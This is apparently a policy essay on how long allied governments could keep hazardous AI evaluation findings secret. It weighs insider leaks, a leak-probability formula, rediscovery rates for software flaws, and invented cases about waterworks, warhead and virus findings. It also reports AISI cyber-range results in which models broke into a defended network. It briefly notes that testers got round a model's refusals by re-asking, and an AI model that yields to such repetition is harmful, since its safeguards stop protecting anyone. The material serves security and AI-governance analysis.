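Historians disagree about how badly this hurt cooperation between the allies. The UK government's *What's the Context?* (2020) records that atomic talks between Britain, the United States and Canada stopped when Fuchs was arrested, but concludes that the relationship did not fundamentally change. Kassimeris and Price (2023), in *'What did you do to them Klaus?'*, call the effect on relations "hugely detrimental". Congress had already cut off most atomic sharing by then, which limited the damage the scandal could do.

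Delisle was a Canadian naval officer who walked into the Russian embassy in Ottawa in July 2007 and offered to sell secrets. He carried on until his arrest in January 2012. He worked at a naval intelligence centre and could read material from all the Five Eyes countries. Prosecutors did not describe what he had sold when they announced his 20-year sentence, but the Public Prosecution Service of Canada's *Sentence in R. v. Delisle* (2013) gives his earnings as $111,817. A senior Canadian intelligence official told the court that there was "a risk we might be cut off of certain intelligence", according to The Moscow Times' *Canadian Spy Damaged Country's Credibility* (2013). It isn't clear that any ally did cut Canada off.

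Snowden was a contractor at NSA. The House Intelligence Committee's *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016) estimates that he took 1.5 million classified documents, and nobody stopped him before he left the country. News stories based on the documents began in June 2013 and described how NSA and its allies collected internet users' data on a huge scale. The committee called the damage tremendous, but The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) sets out objections to the report from Snowden and other critics.

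The diplomatic trouble came mostly from countries outside Five Eyes. Germany summoned the American ambassador after learning that the NSA had eavesdropped on Chancellor Angela Merkel, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will Pentagon leak sour US relationship with its allies?*. Sharing within Five Eyes seems to have survived very well. Prospect describes the exchange of intercepts as automatic and immediate, and quotes a British parliamentary committee that still found "unparalleled levels of integration" in 2023.

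Teixeira had the most junior job of the four. He maintained classified computers for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, and received a Top Secret clearance for this work in 2021. From about January 2022, he posted secret material on Discord, a chat platform, to impress people he had met online. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*, the material included hundreds of documents, some of which exposed information about allies. His superiors twice told him to stop looking into intelligence unrelated to his job. He was arrested in April 2023, about fifteen months after his first posts.

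The Australian Department of Defence's *Stupidgate* (2023) predicted a long and expensive review of how the United States manages its data, and raised questions about how closely allies should share. Canada had worried about losing access to intelligence after the Delisle case, but the United States supplies so much of the intelligence that its partners could hardly have cut it off. An AI exchange might depend just as heavily on the United States. If an American leaked a British finding, Britain would probably have to go on sharing.

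### When nobody knows that a secret is gone

Snowden's leak was public, so the agencies learned of it within days. Fuchs and Delisle each gave secrets to a foreign intelligence service, which had good reason to keep quiet. Strangers on the internet could read Teixeira's posts, and some of them passed the material on, but the government kept treating it as secret for more than a year.

For many AI findings, silent theft would be worse than a public leak. Suppose CAISI and AISI are keeping secret a flaw that Heron, the invented model, found in waterworks software. If a newspaper printed the flaw, they could warn every operator that morning and press the manufacturer to fix it. If a spy sold it to a hostile state without their knowledge, they would probably keep the secret as planned, leaving most waterworks operators unaware of a flaw the attackers knew about.

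Looking harder for spies may not help much. Fuchs received his clearance despite MI5's concerns. MI5 watched him for several months in 1947 and found nothing, because he had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet contacts. In 1949 it opened his mail and tapped his telephone, and again found nothing incriminating. American codebreakers had led investigators to him by reading Soviet messages, which poor Soviet security made possible. MI5 still needed a confession, because using the messages in court would have revealed that the allies could read them.

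Other spies may never have been caught, so these cases can't show how often shared secrets leak. The allies would be safest if they set the deadline for fixing a flaw as if an adversary already knew about it.

### A formula for leaks

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. He wanted to test conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, but the same calculation could apply to any secret that one insider can expose.

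Suppose that N people know the secret and that each has the same small chance, p, of exposing it in a given year. The chance that one person keeps quiet all year is 1 − p, and the chance that everyone does is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one leak that year, φ, is therefore:

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes uses φ as a steady yearly rate. The chance L that the secret has come out after t years is then:

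L = 1 − e^(−φt)

To find p, Grimes worked backwards from three secrets that had come out, assuming that each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it happened. The first was PRISM, an NSA surveillance programme that had run for about six years when Snowden revealed it. The NSA had some 30,000 staff, which gives a p of about 4 in a million. Grimes got almost the same figure from the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. The third case, bogus forensic evidence at the FBI, also lasted six years but involved only about 500 people, which gives a p of 245 in a million, about 60 times the PRISM figure.

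The table applies the formula to ten years of secrecy. Grimes used only the lower value of p for his main results because he wanted his assumptions to favor the secret-keepers.

| People who know | p = 4 in a million | p = 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 32% | over 99% |
| 100,000 | 96% | over 99% |

Five weeks after the paper appeared, Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed a mistake that affects groups whose size changes. The original formula multiplied the current rate by all the time that had passed. When members of a group died, the calculated chance that their secret had *ever* come out could go down, which is impossible. The corrected formula adds up the rate as it changes:

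L = 1 − e^(−∫φ dt), with the integral running from 0 to t

The table assumes a constant number of people, so the correction doesn't affect it. But the number who know an AI finding will often grow. Suppose 200 people know about Heron's flaw for the first year and 2,000 for the next four. With p at 4 in a million, the corrected formula gives a 3.2% chance of exposure after five years. The original would give 3.9%, as though all 2,000 had known from the beginning. (People who move to another job still count, because they still know.)

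After the correction, Grimes still uses φ as a rate, although it is a probability and so can never be more than 1, however many people know. If 100,000 people each had an independent chance of leaking every year, the chance of a leak within ten years would be 98% rather than 96%. The difference is negligible when few people know.

### How far to trust the numbers

The value of p is much less certain than the algebra. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that Grimes could only use secrets that had come out. Nobody can count the secrets that people are still keeping, so his p may be too high. Grimes also counted everyone who worked at each institution, although far fewer knew the secret, and this makes p too low. If only 1,000 people at NSA knew about PRISM, p would be 30 times higher. Grimes acknowledged both problems and thought that his large head counts made p too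 low overall. That is plausible, but three cases can't settle it, especially since they have so little in common. In one of them, the Tuskegee study, the researchers published their results in medical journals.

Giving everyone the same p also hides some large differences between people. A technician who has ignored two warnings about reading other people's files is a much greater risk than the average employee. The risk probably also changes with time. Grimes, who restated the model in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, calls the process "memoryless", meaning that a ten-year-old secret is as likely to come out this year as a new one. But people may be most tempted to talk about an AI finding in the first few weeks, while the AI model is in the news.

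The formula also leaves out spying. Grimes assumes that any leak makes the secret public, but Fuchs leaked for eight years without making anything public. L is therefore at best the chance of a public leak, and the chance that a hostile state has the finding is higher by an unknown amount.

For these reasons, the formula is more useful for comparing two lists than for predicting when a secret will come out. As long as the risk is small, doubling the length of a list roughly doubles the risk, whatever the value of p.

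### People the governments don't employ

With AI, most of the people on the list may work for the developer or its contractors, who often learn of a finding first. Suppose 300 people at Heron's developer know about the waterworks flaw, along with 60 at outside firms, 40 officials in Washington and 40 in London. If the two governments halved their own lists, the total would fall only from 440 to 400.

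Many of the 360 people outside government may have no security clearance, which would mean no government has checked their backgrounds or taught them to handle secrets. They have probably promised their employers confidentiality, and could lose their jobs or be sued if they talked. But they might not face prison. Teixeira was imprisoned for disclosing national defence information, and a company's own test result may not count as that if no official has classified it.

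Some employees might have good reasons to talk. All three secrets in Grimes's sample came out because someone inside the institution objected to what it was doing, and at least two of these people had first complained internally. Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors at the FBI. Peter Buxtun went to the press about Tuskegee after managers failed to take his worries seriously. An engineer would be in much the same position if she believed that Heron endangered the water supply and saw her employer and two governments do nothing.

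The allies could reduce this risk by letting company staff complain to an official who can order a warning or a repair. This would help people who would rather not leak, though it might not satisfy everyone. The House committee argued that Snowden could have gone to Congress or an inspector general, but he didn't.

### Shorter lists, clearances and thinner reports

The most obvious remedy is to tell fewer people. After Teixeira's arrest, American defence officials took steps to reduce the number of people with access to classified information, VOA (2023) reported. According to the legal website Just Security, more than a million people held Top Secret clearances, so even vetting that was 99.99% accurate would leave over 100 security risks among them. The same vetting would probably miss no security risks among the 440 people who know about Heron.

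But a short list may leave out the tester who would have noticed a mistake or the engineer who could have written the fix. It also has to include people who never need to read the finding. Teixeira had access because he maintained the computers, and release markings can't stop a technician who can open the files.

Governments could also give clearances to the company staff who handle the most dangerous findings. Officials could then brief them properly, and staff who leaked classified material would face criminal penalties. But all four insiders had been through official vetting, and Teixeira started posting within about a year of getting his clearance.

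Vetting can also harm innocent people. After Fuchs, Britain began much more intrusive checks on people in atomic work, and some scientists could no longer do classified work. Kassimeris and Price describe the case of Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist who had recruited Fuchs and vouched for him. MI5 had intercepted his letters in 1947 and found nothing of interest, but it investigated him again in 1949 and tapped his telephone after Fuchs's arrest.

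AI companies employ many foreigners too, and the American order of June 2026 covered even Anthropic's own foreign staff. A clearance rule might shut out the person who discovered Heron's flaw. She would still know about the flaw but could no longer help officials deal with it.

The last remedy is to send allies the conclusion and keep the dangerous detail at home. A leak in London would then reveal that Heron can attack waterworks, but not how. However, the copies held by the developer could still leak, and British testers would find it hard to check the claim or help with a repair.

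As a compromise, a few allied specialists could read the details without taking copies. A British tester could fly to Washington, study the attack on an American computer and go home with only her assessment of it. This would be slow, and she would remember some of what she read, but London would have no second set of files for someone like Teixeira to find.

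## How long before outsiders find the same thing

Having a British tester read about Heron's attack in Washington avoids putting a second copy of the file in London, but it doesn't stop an outsider from finding the same attack. At the leak rates discussed earlier, there is a 0.2% to 10% chance that any of the 440 people who know about the waterworks flaw will expose it within a year. Independent rediscovery could easily be the bigger danger, because any number of outsiders may be looking and none of them has agreed to keep it secret.

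### A model of the search

Suppose that n teams outside the arrangement are testing Heron, the invented AI model, and that each has the same chance, q, of reaching the secret finding in a given year. A team might be a university group, a security company or a foreign intelligence agency. One team's chance of failing all year is 1 − q. If the teams work independently, the chance S that all of them fail for t years, so that the finding stays undiscovered, is:

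S = (1 − q)^(nt)

The median is the time at which S falls to one half:

t = ln(0.5) ÷ (n × ln(1 − q))

If q is 10%, the median is about 48 days for 50 teams and 480 days for 5. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has a good measurement of q for AI findings and a government can only guess how many capable teams are looking. The table shows how much the median depends on those guesses.

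| Outside teams | q = 1% | q = 10% | q = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 years | 6.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 5 | 14 years | 480 days | 142 days |
| 50 | 1.4 years | 48 days | 14 days |

A plan that relied on the median would fail half the time. With 50 teams and a q of 10%, there is a one-in-ten chance that somebody finds the secret in the first week or so, so officials who wanted to be 90% sure of repairing the flaw first would have to do it by then. There is also a 7% chance that nobody has found it after six months.

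### Waiting for a comparable model

The formula assumes every team can start at once. That is reasonable if Heron is an open-weight model. If its developer gives it only to a few companies, most outsiders have to wait until they can use a similarly capable model.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how long open-weight models take to match the hacking abilities of closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. It compared two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one that was five months older. On a long simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI put the lag at four to seven months,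 down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The middle of that range is 5.5 months. If 50 teams then start searching with a q of 10%, the median is 5.5 months plus 48 days, or about seven months. With five teams it is about 21 months.

The lag is uncertain. AISI did not try to get the most out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be a little shorter. But AISI counted from the closed models' release dates, and government testers with pre-release access may have a finding some weeks before that. The study also covered only hacking, so governments can't use it to estimate how long a finding about viruses would stay secret.

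A sudden advance could also change the lag. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. AISI warned that its estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will match them. Kimi K3 had not matched them when AISI and CAISI tested it that July, although The Decoder described it as the best open-weight model yet at hacking tasks.

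However, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came from rival companies in the same month. If a government had kept a finding about one of them secret, anyone who could test the other might have discovered the same thing. Outsiders may be able to replicate a finding about a restricted model once a competitor launches something similar, which could happen well before an open-weight model catches up.

### Shared tools and public hints

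Fifty teams that all run the same public test count as closer to one independent team than to fifty. If they share five toolkits, and all the teams using the same toolkit succeed or fail together, then n is 5 instead of 50, and the median rises from 48 days to 480.

The protection can disappear quickly, though, because an improvement to one toolkit may lead everyone who uses it to the same discovery in the same week. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), a study of how often people rediscover software flaws, gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL. It went unnoticed for three years until a Google engineer and a Finnish security firm each found it within a few days of the other. This may have been a coincidence, but people who follow the same news and use similar tools will often look in the same places.

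An AI model is a shared tool too. Suppose Heron finds the waterworks flaw in one run out of ten. If the runs are independent, an outsider who runs Heron on the same software 22 times has a 90% chance of finding it. AISI put the cost of a long simulated attack at about $85 with one of Anthropic's models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, 22 runs would cost between about $26 and $1,870. Cost would do little to keep the flaw secret. It stays secret mainly because nobody outside has thought to run Heron on that control unit.

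Publishing a headline result can remove that protection. If Washington announces that Heron can take over a waterworks through its control unit, each team has a better idea of where to look. If q rises from 10% to 30%, the median for 50 teams falls from 48 days to 14. If the news also doubles the number of teams, the median falls to a week.

In ordinary software too, one discovery can prompt others to look for related flaws. Herr and colleagues describe how two well-known researchers, Tavis Ormandy and Natalie Silvanovich, kept finding flaws in Microsoft's Malware Protection Engine. Anyone who followed their work could conclude that there were more to find. In 2015, researchers announced a flaw in Android's Stagefright library that let an attacker take over a phone by sending it a media message. The fix left many related flaws in place, and more than one party later found several of them.

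A headline's wording determines how much it reveals. A criminal who reads "Heron is unusually good at attacking industrial systems" learns which model to use, but still has thousands of products to search. A warning to disconnect one manufacturer's unit reveals much more because it identifies the product, even if it doesn't mention AI. Officials may still have to issue that warning, but they should expect to have less time for the repair once they do.

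### A secret invention at GCHQ

A case from cryptography shows how long a state can stay ahead when outsiders don't know there is anything to find. People exchanging coded messages used to need a secret key shared beforehand, perhaps by courier. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ wrote that they might not need to share one in advance. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and in 1974 Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line.

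GCHQ kept all of this secret. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis explains that most scientists want to be the first to publish, but cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know as little as possible about it.

In 1976 two American researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published the same idea, now called public-key cryptography, along with a method like Williamson's. A year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced the RSA method, which The Aperiodical describes as essentially what Cocks had found four years before. A history from the US Department of Defense says that Diffie and Hellman did not know about the British work, which GCHQ disclosed only in 1997. *Going to War over Prime Numbers*, a press article from the time, reports that Diffie accepted that GCHQ had invented public-key cryptography in parallel.

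GCHQ therefore had the general idea about six years before outsiders published it, Cocks's method about four years before, and Williamson's about two. Six years is close to the model's median for a single team if q is 10%, which seems plausible for a subject that few people outside government studied. But one case can't confirm the model. Another country's codebreakers might have had the same idea in 1972 and kept it secret, so GCHQ's lead was at most six years.

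The dates also fit the argument about headlines. Diffie and Hellman showed that public-key encryption should be possible but did not give a complete method. Outsiders found one about a year after reading their paper, whereas GCHQ took more than three years to get from Ellis's idea to Cocks's method. The outsiders had an advantage, though, because anyone who read the paper could work on the problem.

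Secrecy also had a drawback. Schneier on Security's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* notes that GCHQ did not see its invention, public-key encryption, as a solution to managing keys and never thought of digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. It suggests that the needs of businesses and private citizens did not occur to people whose job was to protect a military. Public-key methods now underlie most routine security on the internet. A few allied governments that kept an AI test method to themselves might similarly miss its best defensive use.

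AI findings probably won't stay exclusive for as long as GCHQ's idea did. Mathematicians in 1970 had to invent the method themselves, and Britain's atomic scientists needed plutonium as well as knowledge. A team repeating a test on Heron can use a model that somebody else has already built.

### Two counts of rediscovered software flaws

In 2017 two groups tried to measure how often people independently find the same software flaw, and got very different answers. Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* presented a study by RAND, an American research institute, of 207 "zero-days", which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, and the attack programs built for them between 2002 and 2016. The flaws and programs belonged to a private research group that RAND used as a stand-in for a national intelligence agency.

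RAND divided the 14 years into intervals. At the end of each one, it counted how many of the group's flaws other people had found and made public, then removed those from the stock. The median share removed was 5.7% for one-year intervals and 0.87% for 90-day intervals. Over the whole 14 years, the share was 40%.

Herr and colleagues used public records and data from Google instead. They collected reports of serious flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, and counted a rediscovery when two different parties reported the same flaw. Of the 2,679 flaws, 340 (12.7%) had been rediscovered. The rate was 3.5% for OpenSSL, 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.

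| Flaws | Rediscovered within three months | Within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon: 207 in a private stock | 0.87% | 5.7% |
| Herr and colleagues: 1,798 in Chrome | 9.5% | 10.2% |
| Herr and colleagues: 352 in Android | 20.2% | 21.9% |

The figures from Herr and colleagues correct earlier ones. In July 2017, *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) put the rediscovery rate at 15% to 20% a year. It also suggested that flaws the NSA was keeping secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use. A security blog, CyberSecPolitics (2017), then checked the 468 Chrome flaws that the paper had counted as rediscovered and found that most were repeat reports of the same problem by Google's automated testing system. The blog estimated that only about 45 were genuine, which would make the rate 1.3%. Another CyberSecPolitics post argued that RAND's figure, unlike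 the 20% figure, matched the experience of professional flaw-hunters.

Within days, Herr and Schneier (2017) admitted in *What You See Is What You Get* that they had trusted unreliable labels and overstated the claim about the NSA. They checked the Chrome records by hand, and the revised paper came out in October.

The remaining disagreement is partly about what to count. The blog's count included only flaws that had an official catalogue number or had earned a reward. Herr and colleagues also counted a flaw if Google's testing system and an outsider had each found it, since attackers can use automated tools too. Their approach is probably the better guide for AI findings, because many people will be searching with the same models.

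The two studies also measured different things. RAND measured how often the public finds a flaw that a skilled, secretive group already has, while Herr and colleagues counted any two people who reported the same flaw. The flaws such a group holds may be harder to find. Both methods miss some rediscoveries. RAND could not detect when a rival agency found a flaw and kept it secret, and Herr and colleagues could count duplicates only until the maker published a fix.

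RAND's numbers have other weaknesses. Herr and colleagues calculate that only about 127 of the flaws RAND studied had accurate dates. BASIC, a British security think tank, considers the 5.7% figure too low and points out that some of the dates came from people's memories. RAND's estimates of how long flaws last also suggest faster discovery, since a quarter became public within about 18 months, although the average was 6.9 years.

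The difference matters to governments that keep flaws for spying. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if rediscovery is rare enough, officials will rarely choose to tell a software maker about a flaw. Based on his first, higher figures, Herr told CyberScoop that agencies should keep fewer flaws or examine each one more strictly.

A larger study supports a rate between the two extremes. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 31,000 reports about Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. In the versions that ordinary people use, 8.6% of Chromium's flaws and 9.3% of Firefox's were rediscovered. Rediscoveries cluster soon after the first report. For unrepaired flaws in Chromium, the study's fitted curve puts the chance of rediscovery at about 2% in the first week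 and 0.4% in the thirteenth. They conclude that a limited number of flaws are easy to find, and that the rest may stay hidden for a long time.

This is a problem for the simple model, which gives every finding the same q. Suppose instead that half of all findings are easy, with a q of 19%, and half are hard, with a q of 1%. The average q is still 10%, but with 50 teams the median time until outsiders make the same finding is now about 79 days. After a year, 30% of findings are still secret, compared with only 0.5% if every finding had the same q.

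Even the mixed version predicts far more rediscovery than any of these studies found. At a constant yearly rate, Android's 21.9% would give a median time to rediscovery of nearly three years, and RAND's 5.7% would give almost twelve. The illustrative numbers are therefore probably too pessimistic for a single flaw in a large program, where most people searching will find something else. They may be more realistic for a broad capability, which many different tests could reveal. But all the data come from before late 2022, when far fewer people could use an AI model to search for flaws. Easier searching with AI will probably raise the rates, though nobody can yet tell by how much.

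### How long each part of a finding would last

The table combines this evidence with the three kinds of access to a model. The entries are judgements rather than measurements, and they assume that nobody leaks.

| | Open-weight model | Public service | Restricted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline result | Days or weeks | Weeks | Four to seven months for hacking, or less if a rival launches a similar model |
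| Test method | Weeks or months | Months | Several months longer than for a public service |
| Software flaw | Weeks if people aim the model at that software; possibly years if they don't | Similar, but safeguards slow some people down | Possibly years, though other tools may find it |

Allies should expect to keep very little secret about an open-weight model, except perhaps a particular flaw. The model's safeguards are a weak obstacle to outsiders testing it. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's short tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. Governments would gain little by classifying the overall result and should concentrate on getting the flaw repaired.

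The developer's control over a public service lowers q for outsiders who want to see the model's full abilities. But many people use a popular service, so n may be large. A foreign government could also pay for accounts under false names, and the developer might not notice.

Secrecy is most useful when the model is restricted, because outsiders can't start the same work until they have a comparable model. This delay protects the headline result and the test method better than it protects the flaw, because restricting Heron removes only one way of finding the flaw.

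The time outsiders would need to find instructions for making a pathogen is harder to estimate. If the instructions depend on something that only the best models can work out, they may stay secret until other models catch up. If Heron mostly combined published research, an expert could do the same without it.

### What defenders can do with a few months

A secret that lasts only a few months can still be worth an international agreement, because a few months is often enough time to fix a software flaw. Atefi and colleagues found that the makers of Chromium and Firefox took an average of 81 and 74 days, respectively, to repair flaws in their main public versions. The seven months in the worked example is more than twice either average. By convention, researchers wait 90 days after reporting a flaw to its maker before they publish it, according to CyberScoop.

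Suppose that Heron is a restricted model, and that CAISI finds the waterworks flaw and tells AISI the same day. In the first week, the two governments could tell the manufacturer and ask the most exposed waterworks to disconnect the control unit from the internet. The manufacturer could spend the next two or three months writing and testing a repair. That would leave waterworks about four months to install it. They may need that long because many can't shut down their equipment at short notice.

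The plan is most likely to fail at installation. Herr and colleagues note that users often put off updates for months or longer. Attackers can also learn from a repair where the flaw was, so publishing one raises q sharply. More than 70% of the attack programs in RAND's study took a month or less to develop. The manufacturer should therefore tell waterworks in advance when the update is coming, so they can install it as soon as it arrives.

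A shorter lead is still useful. If Heron is open-weight and 50 teams are searching, the model gives a 27% chance that the flaw stays secret for 90 days, compared with 88% for five teams. With 50 teams, the repair may come too late, but the waterworks could still disconnect the unit on the first day.

A rediscovery doesn't always lead to an attack, because the outsider may be a researcher who reports the flaw to the manufacturer. Atefi and colleagues could identify only 55 flaws in their data that attackers had actually used, though attackers probably used others without anyone noticing. Attackers and paid researchers tend to find different kinds of flaws, so the rates above may not match the rate at which attackers find flaws.

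AISI calls the gap between closed and open-weight models "preparation time". If British testers have access to Heron, they can use it during that time to look for flaws in other equipment in British waterworks, and have those flaws repaired before criminals have a comparable model.

A lead over outsiders is worth less when nobody can fix the danger, as with instructions for making a pathogen. The developer could still strengthen Heron's safeguards before releasing it more widely, but that would help only until a model without safeguards could give the same instructions. Companies that make DNA to order could also learn which requests to refuse, which might make the instructions harder to carry out.

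The lead also shrinks while governments decide whether to share. Suppose American officials said nothing for the 30 days that June's executive order allows them. An ally would then have about six months left if the median lead were seven months, or 18 days if it were 48 days.

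## Three findings followed through the available channels

The time two governments take to decide whether to share a finding depends partly on whether they already have a channel for that kind of danger. Britain and the United States have a treaty covering nuclear weapons, and their cyber agencies already exchange secrets about attacks on computer networks, but the two governments would have to improvise for biological weapons.

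### A model that describes part of a warhead

Heron's developer, an American company, is testing the model before release. A tester asks about nuclear weapons, and Heron gives a detailed account of how part of a warhead works. Nobody at the company can tell whether the account is correct, so they ask the US Energy Department, which runs the American warhead programme. The department's reply is sensitive too, because a "yes" would turn the model's guess into a confirmed design detail.

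Heron's account is probably Restricted Data, which is secret from the moment it is created, even if a machine produced it without official help. A paraphrase of a declassified report would not be secret, though.

American courts have never settled whether this rule can bind people who had no access to official secrets. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine, to stop it from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that a journalist had compiled from public sources and interviews. A judge temporarily blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material. An AI developer could make the same free-speech argument as the magazine.

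If the answer is Restricted Data, Heron's parameters might be too, since anyone with a copy could extract the answer. Taken literally, that would make it illegal to release the model. No court appears to have considered this. Officials would more likely classify the answer and ask the company to stop Heron from giving it.

The 1958 agreement could probably carry the finding to Britain. The definition of classified information in the United Nations Treaty Series text includes Restricted Data, whoever discovered it. Matching the finding to one of the agreement's purposes is harder. British scientists are unlikely to need Heron's help to improve their own weapons. Article II also covers assessing what potential enemies could do in "the employment of atomic weapons", but employing a weapon is different from designing one. Defence planning may fit best, if both governments agree that Britain needs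 the finding for that.

The report would then go to a few people at AWE and the Ministry of Defence. AISI's testers could read it only if they had clearances and the US government allowed it. Australia and New Zealand could not receive the details through Five Eyes membership alone, because American law requires a nuclear agreement for sharing Restricted Data.

If a London company's model could give the same answer, British officials would want the company to block it. But Article V lets them use American information only for defence plans unless the two governments agree on a civil use. Keeping warhead designs away from hostile states arguably counts as defence, but stopping a product launch looks more like ordinary regulation. Officials would also have to tell the company's engineers what to block, and Article VI forbids sharing the information with unauthorised people.

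It would be safer for AISI to test the London model itself and ask AWE's scientists, who know warheads from their own work, to judge the answers. Britain could then act on its own finding, though Washington might still object that AISI had learned where to look from the American report.

Even a technical fix could create problems over patent rights. If AISI used the American information to invent a filter that recognises such answers, Article IX would require Britain to give the US government the rights to the invention in the United States. Britain would keep a free licence for government use, and it could apply for a patent only under agreed secrecy procedures.

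The confirmed answer could stay secret for years. Outsiders with a comparable model could ask it the same question, but like Heron's developer, they couldn't tell a correct design from a plausible mistake.

### AISI's hardest network test

The next finding is real. AISI reported on 1 December 2026 that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that was its hardest hacking test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the network, which AISI built with SpecterOps, an American security firm. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, helped review the design. The imaginary company's corporate, management and research divisions each had their own Active Directory, Microsoft's system for controlling who can log in to what. The network also signed or encrypted its internal traffic and ran software that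 looks for attacks on individual computers.

Each model started on a computer connected to the network, without a username or password for the network. The goal was to recover the scrambled password of the research division's main administrator account, which would give the model control of the Windows computers there. Unlike in its earlier tests, AISI had not planted a route for the model to find. The models formed and tested theories about the defences, and built or repaired their own tools.

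| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI had spent five months on the test and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The fastest run cost about $50.

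The test conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, and no human or AI defenders were watching the network. A Windows feature that protects passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal systems from the start. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI describing this as "a position of assumed compromise", as though an attacker had already got inside. AISI plans to fix the mistake and test models from both outside and inside the network. It still believes the models can do more than it measured, and called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

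AISI would have gained little by keeping the headline result secret, because OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking in September. Under one definition in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a Critical model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal, which is close to what AISI saw. Irregular, a private testing company, has published similar evidence. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 39% of hard challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

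That leaves the details for the Five Eyes cyber agencies. The imaginary company in the test ran real Windows software, so some of the models' techniques might work elsewhere. The agencies would want to read the transcripts of successful runs and find out whether later updates, or the missing Windows feature, would stop the attack. Peter Haigh, NCSC's deputy technology chief, warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could get into some British company networks by themselves.

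AISI controls the test and its conclusions, though its contract with OpenAI may limit what it can pass on. If the transcripts revealed a new flaw in Windows, Microsoft would have to repair it. The UKUSA agreement doesn't oblige Britain to send any of this to the United States, because it covers communications intelligence. The cyber agencies could still share it voluntarily, and events that same week suggest they do share this kind of information.

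On 2 December NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting some encryption in current use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat and gave no details. The next day NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that there had been a new and valid discovery. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms, and said that questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA".

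This is the clearest public example of allies confidentially sharing a hazardous finding from AI companies. Apparently the companies gave the finding to NSA, which then passed it to NCSC. Neither AISI nor CAISI appears in the accounts. It isn't clear how much NCSC received. Whitehouse said the discovery was unrelated to a theoretical attack that Anthropic had published that Monday, but NSA could have told him that without explaining the method.

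The capability that AISI measured won't stay exclusive for long. Haigh estimated that open-weight models lag by four to six months and expected them to match GPT-6 Astra during 2027. Astra launched in early September, so that could happen as soon as January to March. The plan is most likely to fail at the step where ordinary organisations have to protect themselves before then. NCSC wants them to repair vulnerabilities within hours, and Haigh acknowledged that none of his advice was new.

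### Help with a biological agent

In an uplift study, AISI asks volunteers to plan the production of a dangerous virus, and those with Heron do far better than those with only the internet. The experts who mark the plans notice that Heron solved a problem that beginners usually can't, and the transcripts show how it did so.

Unlike warhead information, that explanation isn't secret by default. British officials can classify AISI's report, and government staff who leaked it could face prosecution. In the United States, Executive Order 13526 of 2009 lets officials classify information about the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction, but only if the government owns, controls, produced or commissioned it. They could therefore classify a government study of Heron, but probably not the same result if the developer got it with its own volunteers.

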